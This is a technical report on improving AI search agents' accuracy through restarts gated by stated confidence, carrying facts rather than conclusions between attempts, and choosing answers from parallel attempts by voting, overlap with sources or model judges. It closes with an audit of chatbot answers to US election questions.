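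These intervention results come from one attempt per question and condition, with the models' extended reasoning turned off, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The researchers also found that a grading error can easily create a false effect of this kind. In a side experiment, 154 of 400 answers passed without a hint and none of 400 passed with a wrong hint. Every rejected answer was correct, but the models had added a source marker after it, as the prompt asked, and the grading code treated the marker as part of the answer.

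### What to keep from a failed attempt

Even a failed attempt can leave useful material behind. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that had searched for 145 rounds and collected about 700,000 characters of text without finding a candidate answer. Its history included two results that pointed to the answer, but it had not opened them. The researchers replaced the history with one of 12 summaries and let the agent continue. With 11 of the summaries, the agent mostly succeeded, in a median of 14 actions, compared with 49 for the original agent. The best summary highlighted the unopened results, and the agent finished in three rounds. Most of the others left those results out and listed only the clues and the searches so far. This is a single case, but it suggests that even a mediocre summary can be better than a very long history.

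Summaries also carry bad plans into the next attempt. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried on-screen puzzles after reaching a dead end. In all 24 summaries carried into a retry, the agent attributed the failure to execution or to what it could see. Fifteen included instructions to continue with the failed plan, and none included a different one. An agent that misunderstood its problem the first time will probably misdescribe it in the summary.

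When an agent starts again, it seems safer to carry over facts than conclusions. The agent in *Traverse* (2026) chooses when to reset its context. In one successful case, it had been checking Polish military officers one by one. It saved its verified facts and rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection, then reset and changed its approach.

The agent in *Dr-DCI* (2026) goes further and restarts with the documents it has collected but without its earlier reasoning about them. The researchers tried this on 49 questions where the agent had declined to answer and rated its confidence at 70 or below, so there were no correct answers to lose. The restarts produced 17 correct answers, which raised accuracy over all 830 questions from 71.2% to 73.3% at a total cost of $4.44. The researchers did not restart the agent on another 127 questions where it had low confidence but did give an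 answer, because 27 of those answers were right and a pilot had shown that restarting could lose some of them.

A developer can also have the agent restart from the middle of a failed attempt. Guo and colleagues trained a model to identify the earliest wrong step and resume from there, keeping the correct steps before it. This is easy to do with a search agent because searching changes nothing outside the agent, so the code only has to cut the context back to the step before the mistake. On seven sets of factual questions, the method got 56.9% right within three tries, compared with 51.0% for full restarts with a note, though it did slightly worse on HotpotQA. The method needs a way to detect that an attempt failed and a model that can find the wrong step.

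Restarting too early also has drawbacks. *AgentSwing* (2026) treats an agent that discards its history whenever it grows too long as making a series of fresh attempts. Each attempt is less likely to reach an answer, but its answers are more often right. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that discarding history sooner led to fewer inconclusive searches, but also to more tool calls and more attempts that never finished.

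### Restarting when confidence is low

A restart is easiest to justify when the previous attempt produced no answer. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that such restarts are common in evaluations of open models. When an agent reaches its step limit, the code discards the context and starts again. Only the unfinished questions get extra attempts, which add to the cost and may raise the score. A published score may therefore include several undisclosed attempts at some questions.

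An attempt that ends in an answer gives no such sign. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, therefore had the agent state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer and used that to decide whether to try again:

1. Run the agent and record its answer and confidence.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold τ, return the answer.
3. Otherwise, remember the answer if its confidence is the highest so far, and start again.
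4. After N attempts, return the answer with the highest confidence.

They set N to 10. To choose τ, they ran 500 separate questions once each and took the lowest threshold whose accepted answers were at least k% more accurate than the average answer. This requirement is mild, since if the agent gets 30% of questions right and k is 20, accepted answers need to be right only 36% of the time. A stricter threshold improved accuracy but required more attempts, and raising k from 5 to 10 helped much more than raising it from 10 to 20.

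The researchers tested three kinds of restart. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, and on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh. The average number of attempts is in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp-zh | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
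| Restart from nothing | 52.1% (3.76) | 51.6% (2.32) | 41.3% (5.67) | 59.2% (3.43) |
| Restart with a summary | 48.7% (3.31) | 49.2% (2.06) | 40.1% (5.55) | 53.4% (3.74) |
| Restart with earlier answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.87) | 54.0% (2.43) | 41.8% (5.72) | 54.3% (3.68) |
| Any-run accuracy over ten attempts | 70.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 82.0% |

With gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp, ruling out earlier answers raised accuracy from 33.8% to 54.5%, which closed a little more than half of the gap to the any-run accuracy of 70.3%. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same test, ruling out earlier answers closed less than a third of the gap. Voting over all ten attempts did no better than the best restart in three of the four columns.

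Restarting with a summary never gave the best result. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary of a wrong attempt can make the next one overconfident in the same error, much as the wrong hints did for Nemotron. Ruling out earlier answers did best in three columns but was 4.9 points worse than starting from nothing for DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp-zh. The prompt calls the earlier answers incorrect, but the code only checks that their confidence was low. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right most often on that test, so its list of supposedly wrong answers may also have included the most correct ones.

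In one example, the agent had to find a short film about a bullied high schooler, using clues about the director's family and other work to identify the director. The first attempt ran for more than 70 steps and settled on *Dead Kids*, a full-length film, with a confidence of 82. This was below the threshold, so the code started again from scratch. The second attempt found the right answer, *Lipstick*, in 18 steps, with a confidence of 96.

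#### Why badly calibrated confidence still worked

The confidence scores were badly wrong as probabilities. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score between 90 and 94, it was right 53% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b did no better in that range. But accuracy was close to zero below a score of 70 and more than double the average above 95. The algorithm only compares scores with a threshold and with one another. If a model inflated every score by 30 points, the threshold would rise by 30 points too, and the algorithm would make the same decisions. It needs scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which the Princeton researchers call discrimination, but it doesn't need calibrated scores. Users do need calibration to read a score as a probability, so the code shouldn't present the raw score to them as one.

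To decide which questions need extra attempts, the scores only have to identify the hard ones. Returning the highest-scoring answer after the tenth attempt also requires the scores to separate better from worse answers to the same question, and Ou and colleagues' results don't show how well the scores do that.

The prompt also told the agent to assume that every question has an answer, which is true of BrowseComp. The assumption would be risky with real users, because some of their questions have no answer and each extra attempt gives the agent another chance to invent one.

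*AREX* (2026), an agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can accept an answer, restart, or build on its previous attempt. If its confidence is below the threshold, it judges whether the attempt is worth saving. If so, it keeps the verified findings, lists the question's unconfirmed conditions, and starts a new round aimed at those. If not, it discards everything and returns to the original question. It can do this up to five times.

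These extra rounds raised its BrowseComp accuracy from 71.4% to 82.5%. They helped a version that couldn't tidy its own context by a similar amount, from 59.6% to 69.8%. The comparison doesn't separate the rounds that saved earlier work from those that started over.

AREX's confidence scores were also far more informative. It gave 95.9% of its correct answers a score of 90 or more, and 55.2% of its wrong answers a score below 60. If these shares describe the full system, which was 82.5% accurate, then answers with a score of 90 or more were right at least 91% of the time. Its developers trained it to check each condition in a question separately, and a score that sums up such checks is probably more informative than one an ordinary model gives on request.

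### How many attempts to expect

Let s be the probability that an attempt clears the confidence threshold, whether or not its answer is right. Attempt number i + 1 takes place only if the first i all fell short, which has probability (1 − s)ⁱ. Adding these up over at most N attempts gives

expected attempts = (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) / s.

With s = 0.25 and N = 10, this is (1 − 0.056) / 0.25, or about 3.8, close to the 3.76 and 3.87 attempts that gpt-oss-120b needed on BrowseComp.

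The formula assumes that all questions are equally difficult and that attempts are independent. Suppose half of the questions have s = 0.45 and the other half s = 0.05, which keeps the average at 0.25. The easier half takes 2.2 attempts per question on average and the harder half 8.0, for an overall average of 5.1. Unequal difficulty always raises the expected number of attempts, and the hard questions use most of them (78% in this example).

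The extra attempts on the hard half may even do harm. Suppose the agent never gets those questions right, so that the 5% of attempts that clear the threshold are all confident mistakes. The agent then gives a confident wrong answer to 5% of the questions if it makes one attempt at each, and to 40% if it makes up to ten, because every attempt has the same 5% chance of producing a mistake that clears the threshold.

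Lowering the limit to three attempts avoids much of this. The average number of attempts falls from 5.1 to 2.4, and 83% of the easier questions still reach the threshold. Only 14% of the hard ones end in a confident wrong answer.

### When to restart, what to keep and when to stop

The code should restart the agent if the attempt ran out of steps without an answer, or if an outside check found a specific fault, such as a citation that doesn't support the claim. It should restart for low confidence only when confidence falls below a threshold chosen from the developer's own questions. The developer can check the threshold by rerunning the questions that scored below it and counting how many answers the restart fixes and how many it spoils. If the agent abstained because the question has a false premise or no answer yet, the code should accept that and stop.

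A new attempt should keep the documents, with their sources and dates, and any fault found by the check. It should keep a rejected candidate answer only with the passage that rules it out. The old plan and the low-confidence answer should stay in the log, outside the new attempt's context, because an agent that sees them tends to resume the plan and repeat the answer. If a check finds one bad step in an otherwise sound attempt, restarting just before that step saves the most work.

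Suppose the agent in the first worked example had chosen the Australian High Plains and reported their elevation. The notes for the next attempt would record that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into the High Plains and that two countries have regions with that name. The notes would leave out the elevation, and the agent would have to choose the region again.

The agent should stop as soon as an answer clears the threshold, or after three attempts. Three is a starting point that a developer can change after measuring how many right answers each further attempt adds. The agent should stop earlier if two fresh attempts both fail to find any relevant document, because the search tool may not cover the subject. If no answer clears the threshold, the agent should return the one with the highest confidence and label it as unconfirmed, or abstain if that answer's score is in a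 range where the agent is almost never right. The log should record how many attempts each answer took, because when an answer clears the threshold only on the third try, the question is probably hard and the answer is less trustworthy than a first-try answer with the same score.

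## Choosing one answer from several attempts

Restarts happen one after another, so the code can stop as soon as an answer clears the threshold. A developer who runs attempts in parallel gets several answers and has to choose one. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ran the open model GLM 5.1 eight times on each of a sample of questions from BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. At least one attempt was right on 92.6% of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 72.6%.

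### Three rules and an oracle

A majority vote returns the most common answer, even if that answer has fewer than half the votes. A weighted vote gives attempt i a weight wᵢ and returns the answer a with the largest total

V(a) = sum of wᵢ over the attempts that answered a.

A weighted vote in which every weight is 1 is a majority vote. Best-of-N selection ignores agreement and returns the answer from the highest-scoring attempt. The oracle uses the answer key to pick a correct attempt whenever there is one, so it is a benchmark rather than a usable method. Its accuracy is the any-run accuracy, the share of questions that at least one attempt answers correctly. The oracle gap is the difference between the any-run accuracy and the accuracy of a real selection rule.

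The three rules can disagree. Suppose five attempts at the High Plains question from the first worked example return these invented results:

| Attempt | Region whose elevation it reports | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States (right) | 80 |
| 2 | United States (right) | 75 |
| 3 | Australia | 95 |
| 4 | Australia | 30 |
| 5 | Australia | 25 |

A majority vote returns the Australian answer, three votes to two. A confidence-weighted vote returns the American one, 155 to 150. Best-of-N selection returns the Australian answer because it uses only attempt 3. The oracle counts the question as answered correctly.

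Voting also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Kook and colleagues compare the text after lowercasing it and removing surrounding punctuation and a leading "the" or "a". Under that rule, "1,800 to 7,000 feet" and "1,800–7,000 ft" would count as different answers. A model can match answers more loosely, but this requires an extra call.

Some researchers discard empty answers before counting votes. This is sensible on a test where every question has an answer, but it can be harmful with real users, who may ask questions that have no answer. If an agent correctly abstains on an unanswerable question 60% of the time, eight independent attempts will all abstain only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸), so a vote that ignores abstentions would nearly always produce an answer. Counting "no answer" as a candidate avoids this.

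### What a vote does to accuracy

Take a question with two possible answers and five independent attempts, each right with probability 0.6. The vote is right if at least three attempts are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

Voting raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68. By the same calculation, if each attempt is right with probability 0.4, voting lowers accuracy from 0.40 to 0.32. The oracle would score 0.99 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

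Search questions usually have many possible answers, so a vote can pick the right one even when most attempts are wrong. If no two wrong attempts agree, two right attempts out of five are enough to win, and voting over five attempts raises an agent's accuracy from 40% to at least 66%. The result therefore depends on how often wrong attempts agree as well as on how often attempts are right.

Voting works less well when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half of the two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which again averages 60%. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, so overall accuracy falls to 58%.

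Across a whole test, this shows up as correlation between attempts: if one attempt at a question fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Let σ² be the variance of a single attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and ρ the correlation between any two attempts at the same question. The average of N results has variance σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent attempts would have variance σ²/N, so the N correlated attempts are worth only

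effective attempts = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ = 0.5, eight attempts are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent attempts, and adding more attempts cannot raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2. In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is 0.375, so the five attempts are equivalent to two independent ones. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to voting, which can be less accurate than a single attempt, as it was in that example.

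### Why copied text makes a model look sure

A weighted vote needs weights that tend to be higher for right attempts. One candidate is token confidence, which comes from the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote and not from a score it gives itself in words. Kook and colleagues tested a method called DeepConf, which earlier researchers had designed for reasoning without search. For each token, DeepConf takes the k most probable candidates and computes

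C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log pₖ).

The confidence score C is large when one candidate token has almost all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities. DeepConf averages C over every stretch of 1,024 consecutive tokens and weights the attempt by the lowest average, which comes from its least certain stretch.

This works less well for a search agent because the pages it has retrieved are already in its context. When the model copies a name from one of them, each token of the name gets a high probability even if the page is irrelevant, because copying is easy either way. Kook and colleagues call this effect copy inflation.

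Most of the measurements used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba, on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Copied tokens had a log probability 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, so their probabilities were typically about 1.65 times as high. As the share of copied text rose, the scores of different attempts at the same question became more alike, which brought a vote weighted by those scores closer to a simple majority vote. Even on questions that all eight attempts got wrong, the average score was 87% of its peak.

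Two further experiments support a causal explanation. Replacing the documents with a placeholder lowered the log probability of copied tokens about twice as much as that of other tokens. Leaving copied tokens out of the score made attempts at the same question easier to separate in eight of ten set-ups, but made the score worse at telling right attempts from wrong ones in nine of the ten. The copied tokens evidently inflated the score but also contained most of its useful information, so simply removing them does not fix the score.

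The researchers estimated that the median attempt copied 93% of its text, which is probably too high. They counted a token as copied if it appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, even inside a longer word, and an agent that has read dozens of pages has seen most common words. The gap in log probability is more trustworthy because it remained when they left out common words or counted only long ones.

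### Weighting votes by overlap with the sources

Their replacement ignores the model's probabilities and compares each attempt's final answer with the pages that attempt retrieved. The paper calls it Retrieval-Grounded Voting. If T(P) is the set of distinct words in the answer's text, leaving out function words such as "the", and T(d) is the same for document d, the weight is

w = the largest value, over all retrieved documents d, of |T(P) ∩ T(d)| / |T(P)|.

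In the answer "The High Plains rise from 1,800 to 7,000 feet", six words count: high, plains, rise, 1,800, 7,000 and feet. If the best-matching page has "rises" instead of "rise" but contains the other five, the weight is 5/6, or 0.83. Real weights are much lower, often around 0.1, because the agents wrote reports of a few hundred words.

The table shows some of the 20 combinations of model and test, with eight attempts per question. FRAMES questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

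| Test and model | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted by token confidence | Weighted by overlap | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, GLM 5.1 | 57.8% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 78.9% | 92.6% |
| BrowseComp, MiniMax-M2.7 | 37.1% | 40.7% | 46.0% | 50.7% | 59.3% |
| BrowseComp, gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 41.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi DeepResearch | 51.6% | 62.0% | 65.7% | 71.1% | 74.2% |
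| GAIA, Kimi K2.5 | 73.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| FRAMES, GLM 5.1 | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 98.0% |

Overlap weighting gave the best result, or tied for it, in all 20 combinations. For GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp, it closed 61% of the gap between one attempt and the oracle, compared with 43% for a majority vote. However, many of the differences are small. Most tests had 150 questions or fewer, so the 0.7-point gain on FRAMES is a single question.

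The strongest evidence is the Tongyi result, which covers 830 questions. Most of the gain came from 122 questions on which only one or two of the eight attempts were correct. Overlap weighting returned the right answer on 84.4% of these, compared with 49.2% for token confidence. Overlap weighting with four attempts did as well as token confidence with eight, which halves the amount of searching.

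The score works mainly because it reflects whether the agent found the right pages. Correct attempts retrieved 94% of the documents that BrowseComp-Plus marks as relevant, and incorrect attempts retrieved 31%. Numbers and names accounted for most of the difference in score, and common words contributed almost nothing.

#### Well-grounded wrong answers

The same property explains where the method fails. Of the 616 questions with at least one right attempt, overlap weighting chose a wrong answer for 26, and in 24 of those a wrong attempt had retrieved pages on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. One question asked what colour shirt a missing child was wearing, according to a 2018 police description. The child had gone missing several times. Six attempts that gave the wrong colour scored between 0.142 and 0.209 because they quoted the police reports at length, while the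 one attempt that gave the correct answer, red, scored 0.109.

An attempt would also get a high weight if it accurately copied the elevation from the Australian High Plains article, an outdated figure from a genuine page, or a false one from a planted page. In the TREK tests, the best agents failed mostly after they had found the evidence, so overlap weighting will probably help the strongest agents less than it helped the ones in this study.

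The score also depends on having some text to compare. When Kook and colleagues made gpt-oss-120b answer with only a name, overlap weighting did no better than token confidence, at 53.3%. A developer who wants short answers can have the agent write its reasoning and sources first, score that text, and show the user only the answer.

### When the most confident answer wins

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company Meituan, got a different result on a harder test in *LoHoSearch*. They built 544 questions from a network of more than seven million Wikipedia entries, choosing clues that many entries satisfy, and ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each question. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time on average, and at least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence gave the right answer on 24.6% of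 the questions, which beat both majority and weighted voting.

The right answer got far fewer votes on LoHoSearch than in the tests by Kook and colleagues. For GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp, questions answered correctly at least once had an average of five right answers in eight attempts (0.578 × 8 / 0.926). On LoHoSearch the average was 3.9 in 16, so a wrong answer that came up five times would usually win. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues removed questions that an agent had answered correctly in several trials, and voting does best on those questions.

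The two studies also used different kinds of confidence. Kook and colleagues took the weights that did poorly from token probabilities, while LoHoSearch used the confidence score the model states with its answer. An appendix to *Beyond Confidence* also tests stated confidence as a voting weight. On BrowseComp, weighting by stated confidence beat a majority vote for all five models and matched or beat overlap weighting for three. On the three easier tests, it did worse than a majority vote in 6 of 15 cases.

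Other studies fit the same pattern. In Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLELMUSE*, weighting by token confidence did slightly worse than a majority vote on BrowseComp for three of four models. With stated confidence, the results reverse. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran three models eight times each on 150 BrowseComp questions:

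| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted by stated confidence | Most confident answer | Fewest tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% | 32.7% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 67.3% |

Returning the answer from the shortest attempt also beat a majority vote (last column), which makes sense because wrong attempts tend to run longer. In the tests by Li and colleagues, picking the attempt with the most tool calls did worse than a single attempt, at 17.0% against 30.9% for the small model gpt-oss-20b on BrowseComp.

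As in the restart experiments, stated confidence helped to pick out good answers despite being badly calibrated: DeepSeek-V4-Flash's calibration error on LoHoSearch was 48%.

When several attempts usually reach the right answer, returning one attempt's answer is riskier than taking a weighted vote. Kook and colleagues compared the two methods using the overlap score. With eight attempts, accuracy was 74.0% for the weighted vote and 69.3% for the highest-scoring attempt, because choosing a single attempt gives the others no chance to outvote a wrong answer with a high score. When they chose the attempt by token confidence instead, accuracy fell from 61.5% with four attempts to 60.7% with eight, since more attempts gave more chances for a confident mistake.

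### Having a model read the attempts

Another way to choose is to have a model weigh the evidence from all the attempts. Eight full transcripts won't fit into one context window, so Lee and colleagues built an agent that can list the final answers, search the transcripts for keywords and read selected steps. On BrowseComp it scored 56.0%, 62.7% and 71.3% with the three models in the table above, higher than any voting or selection rule. A model that read only the eight final answers scored 53.3%, 61.3% and 70.7%. The difference is one to four questions out of 150, so the transcripts add little for short factual answers. They helped much more with long reports.

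Across the six tests, the agent added 5.7% to the cost of running the eight attempts, while reading only the final answers added 3.7%. Summarising every attempt beforehand added 41% and did no better than the agent on factual questions.

When a stronger model read the attempts of GLM-4.7-Flash, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose above the any-run figure, which is the share of questions that at least one attempt answered correctly. This is possible because a model that reads several failed attempts can combine their partial findings into a correct answer. The any-run figure is therefore an upper limit only for methods that pick one of the existing answers.

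*TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) uses a small trained network to choose an answer. It treats each search and retrieved passage as a point in a graph and links passages from different attempts when they have the same text or come from the same document. Information spreads along these links, and the network scores each answer using the passages from the attempt that produced it. The network was trained on attempts already marked right or wrong.

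With 16 attempts, the network averaged 78.6% over three tests of long searches, 3.1 points above a majority vote. On easier questions attempted by a model without search training, it used eight attempts and came within 0.4 points of a vote over 64. It processed questions at least ten times as fast as methods that have a large model write the answer. The network must be trained on marked attempts, but one network worked for several agents without retraining.

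A model that checks answers can also make the final choice worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan sequences of disaster-response tools, a task without web search but with many candidate plans per question. A model that checked candidates against the tools' specifications corrected 90 wrong choices made by majority vote but overturned 175 right ones. Blind self-correction failed in the same way.

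A model that checks answers may do better with a narrower task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, line up the reasoning of several attempts, find where they diverge, and have a model compare only the evidence at those points. This beat a majority vote by about 3.2 points on average, while a model that judged whole answers did about as well as the vote. The tests used small models and mostly mathematics, so the gain for web search is unknown.

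### When a better agent beats more attempts

No selection rule can return an answer that none of the attempts found. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues at UCLA (2026) measured how much this matters by giving a simpler agent, SLEUTH, as much computation as their own. Their agent splits a question into subquestions and records which depend on which. A separate checking agent compares each finding with its cited source before later steps use it. SLEUTH keeps a running list of facts, guesses and open questions.

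Both agents used gpt-oss-120b and the same 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The vote took the most common non-empty answer.

| Runs of SLEUTH per question | Majority vote | At least one run right | Computation compared with one run of PANINI-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 61.3% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 63.3% | 69.3% | 0.57 |
| 7 | 65.3% | 70.0% | 0.97 |
| 8 | 64.7% | 70.0% | 1.12 |

Voting over SLEUTH's runs was most accurate with seven runs, though it beat eight runs by only one question. Voting helped more than the table suggests, because the first run happened to be a good one. SLEUTH's runs averaged 55.5%, so voting over seven runs gained about ten points over a typical run. One run of PANINI-DR scored 73.3%, more than a perfect selector could have got from eight runs of SLEUTH.

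Checking findings early accounts for much of PANINI-DR's lead. Without the checks, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 57.3%. If an agent misidentifies a person in its second step, every later search is about the wrong person, and voting at the end can't correct the error unless other attempts identified the right one.

The advantage was smaller on other tests. On FRAMES, PANINI-DR scored 79.1% and SLEUTH 77.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. On MoNaCo, which mixes single-answer questions with ones that ask for lists, PANINI-DR came fifth out of eight agents. Turali and colleagues also had to rebuild SLEUTH from its published description, and they used only one language model. The result is good evidence that repeated attempts can be the wrong way to use a budget on hard multi-step questions, but not that they always are.

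### Wrong answers that recur

Voting works best when wrong attempts give different answers, but they often give the same one. One reason is that the model's memory suggests a famous candidate each time, so repeating the question reproduces the mistake. Kook and colleagues describe a question about an architect who had served in the Second World War and appeared on television. Three attempts named Denys Lasdun, a well-known British architect who fits some of the clues, and two found the right man, the much less famous Raffaele Contigiani. On another question, three attempts chose *Crazy Rich Asians* and only one chose the right film, *Last Christmas*.

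Attempts can also make the same mistakes because they search the same collection. When Kook and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a Wikipedia collection that did not cover the FRAMES questions well, a single attempt scored 59.6%, a majority vote 58.7% and overlap weighting 60.0%. These scores differ by only a question or two, but majority voting usually improves on a single attempt, and here it did not. An outdated page that ranks first for the obvious query would also affect every attempt in the same way.

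The planning study gives the clearest count of how often a vote discards a right answer. Across 11 sets of candidate plans for 183 tasks, the majority vote chose a wrong plan on 10% to 19% of tasks even though a correct one was among the candidates. Chen and colleagues examined 60 cases and found that the winning plan contained a real error, not just different wording, in 57. In one set, the vote stopped improving after eight candidates per task, but the number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 143 to 153 by the 32nd candidate.

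#### Errors shared between models

Using several models should help if they make different mistakes, but current models make many of the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without search on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

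The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the majority vote beat a typical model by nearly ten points, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, though a developer with a test set can find out.

They also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). An oracle figure like this means little when there are few possible answers, but it is more informative for open questions such as BrowseComp's, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

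*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Random choices would agree a third of the time. Actual agreement was much higher, and was 97% for two closely related Llama models. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make the votes less varied.

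*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5. The comparison is only approximate, because the human figures come from a different study and any forecaster will be wrong about a real surprise.

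### Making the attempts differ

If a model tends to start with the same query, the code can give each attempt a different starting point, such as a different clue from the question. No study in this report tested this directly, but when the Adobe assistant's attempts differed, they most often diverged at the search queries.

Li and colleagues run one attempt in full, find the steps where the model was least certain, and start the other attempts from there. Uncertainty about what to search for was highest at the very beginning, before the agent had any evidence. Branching at uncertain steps raised the average accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp from 34.9% to 39.9%, but raised DeepSeek-V3.1's by less than a percentage point. Branching also used up to 28% fewer tokens. The branches inherit any mistakes made before the branching point, and the researchers didn't measure whether the remaining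 errors became more varied.

Changing the prompt can matter more than using an elaborate search method. For GPT-4o-mini in the planning study, a different prompt raised the number of tasks with at least one correct plan from 139 to 154, at almost the same cost. Tree search with the new prompt reached 153 tasks. Voting selected a correct plan for only 129 of the 154 tasks, up from 121 with the old prompt, so about half of the gain was lost in selection.

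Using different search providers would give attempts different pages, but a poor provider would mostly add wrong votes, given how far GPT-5.4's accuracy fell with unfamiliar search tools in the TREK tests. If the attempts use different models, the evidence on shared errors favours choosing models from different developers and weighting each one by its accuracy on the agent builder's own questions.

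### Which method to use

A developer can use any-run accuracy on a test set to judge whether selection is worth the trouble. If it is only a few points above the accuracy of a single attempt, better selection can gain at most those few points. If the gap is large, the developer can take the questions that at least one attempt answered correctly and count how many attempts were right on each. A majority vote is a good starting point when most attempts were right, and weights matter more when few were. The costs below don't include the attempts themselves. The pairing of methods with cases is partly inference, because no study has compared all the methods on the same attempts.

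| Case | Method | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, and most attempts are right | Majority vote, with "no answer" as a candidate | Almost none |
| Wrong attempts often never found the right page, and answers come with an explanation | Vote weighted by overlap with the sources | About 0.3 milliseconds of computing per attempt |
| Hard questions where few attempts are right | Most confident answer, or a vote weighted by stated confidence | None if the agent already states its confidence, otherwise one short request per attempt |
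| Attempts disagree and an error would be costly | A strong model that reads the final answers, and the transcripts if needed | About 4% to 6% of the cost of eight attempts |
| Many questions, and a stock of attempts already marked right or wrong | A trained selector such as TRACE | Training, then far less computing than a large model |
| No attempt finds the answer | An agent that checks each finding before using it | For PANINI-DR, about as much computing as seven runs of a simpler agent |
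| All attempts rely on the same doubtful page | A further search for an independent source, since no rule for choosing among these attempts can help | At least one more search |

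## Auditing AI search products on real questions

A developer can log every search an agent makes, compare its attempts and change the rule that picks an answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question or reads the AI summary above Google's results gets one answer and some links, and so do outside auditors (journalists, charities, academics and companies with a commercial interest). Auditors ask questions whose answers they know and grade the responses. This measures delivered accuracy, the accuracy of the answer the user receives after any retries and selection. The figure depends heavily on how the auditors chose the questions, which version of the product they used and what they counted as wrong.

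### Voting rules in ten American states

Election rules suit an audit well because official answers exist and many of them changed recently. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, reports 2,400 answers from six chatbots to 200 questions, each asked in English and Spanish. The questions covered ten states, with 15 practical questions per state, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?", and five loaded ones, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?"

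The researchers tested the versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark that consumers get for free. In June 2026, they asked each model every question once, with web search on and no earlier conversation. They used developer interfaces (APIs) for five of the models and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand.

They wrote reference answers from official websites. A language model then flagged possible omissions and errors in the answers to the practical questions, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

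| Grade for practical questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Right at the core, but missing something that could trip up a voter | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The headline figure is that 29% of English answers fell short, more than double the share that contained outdated or false information. Both numbers are defensible. An answer that omits a registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but giving the wrong deadline is a different and worse failure, and a reader who sees only "29%" will probably assume that all those answers contained wrong information.

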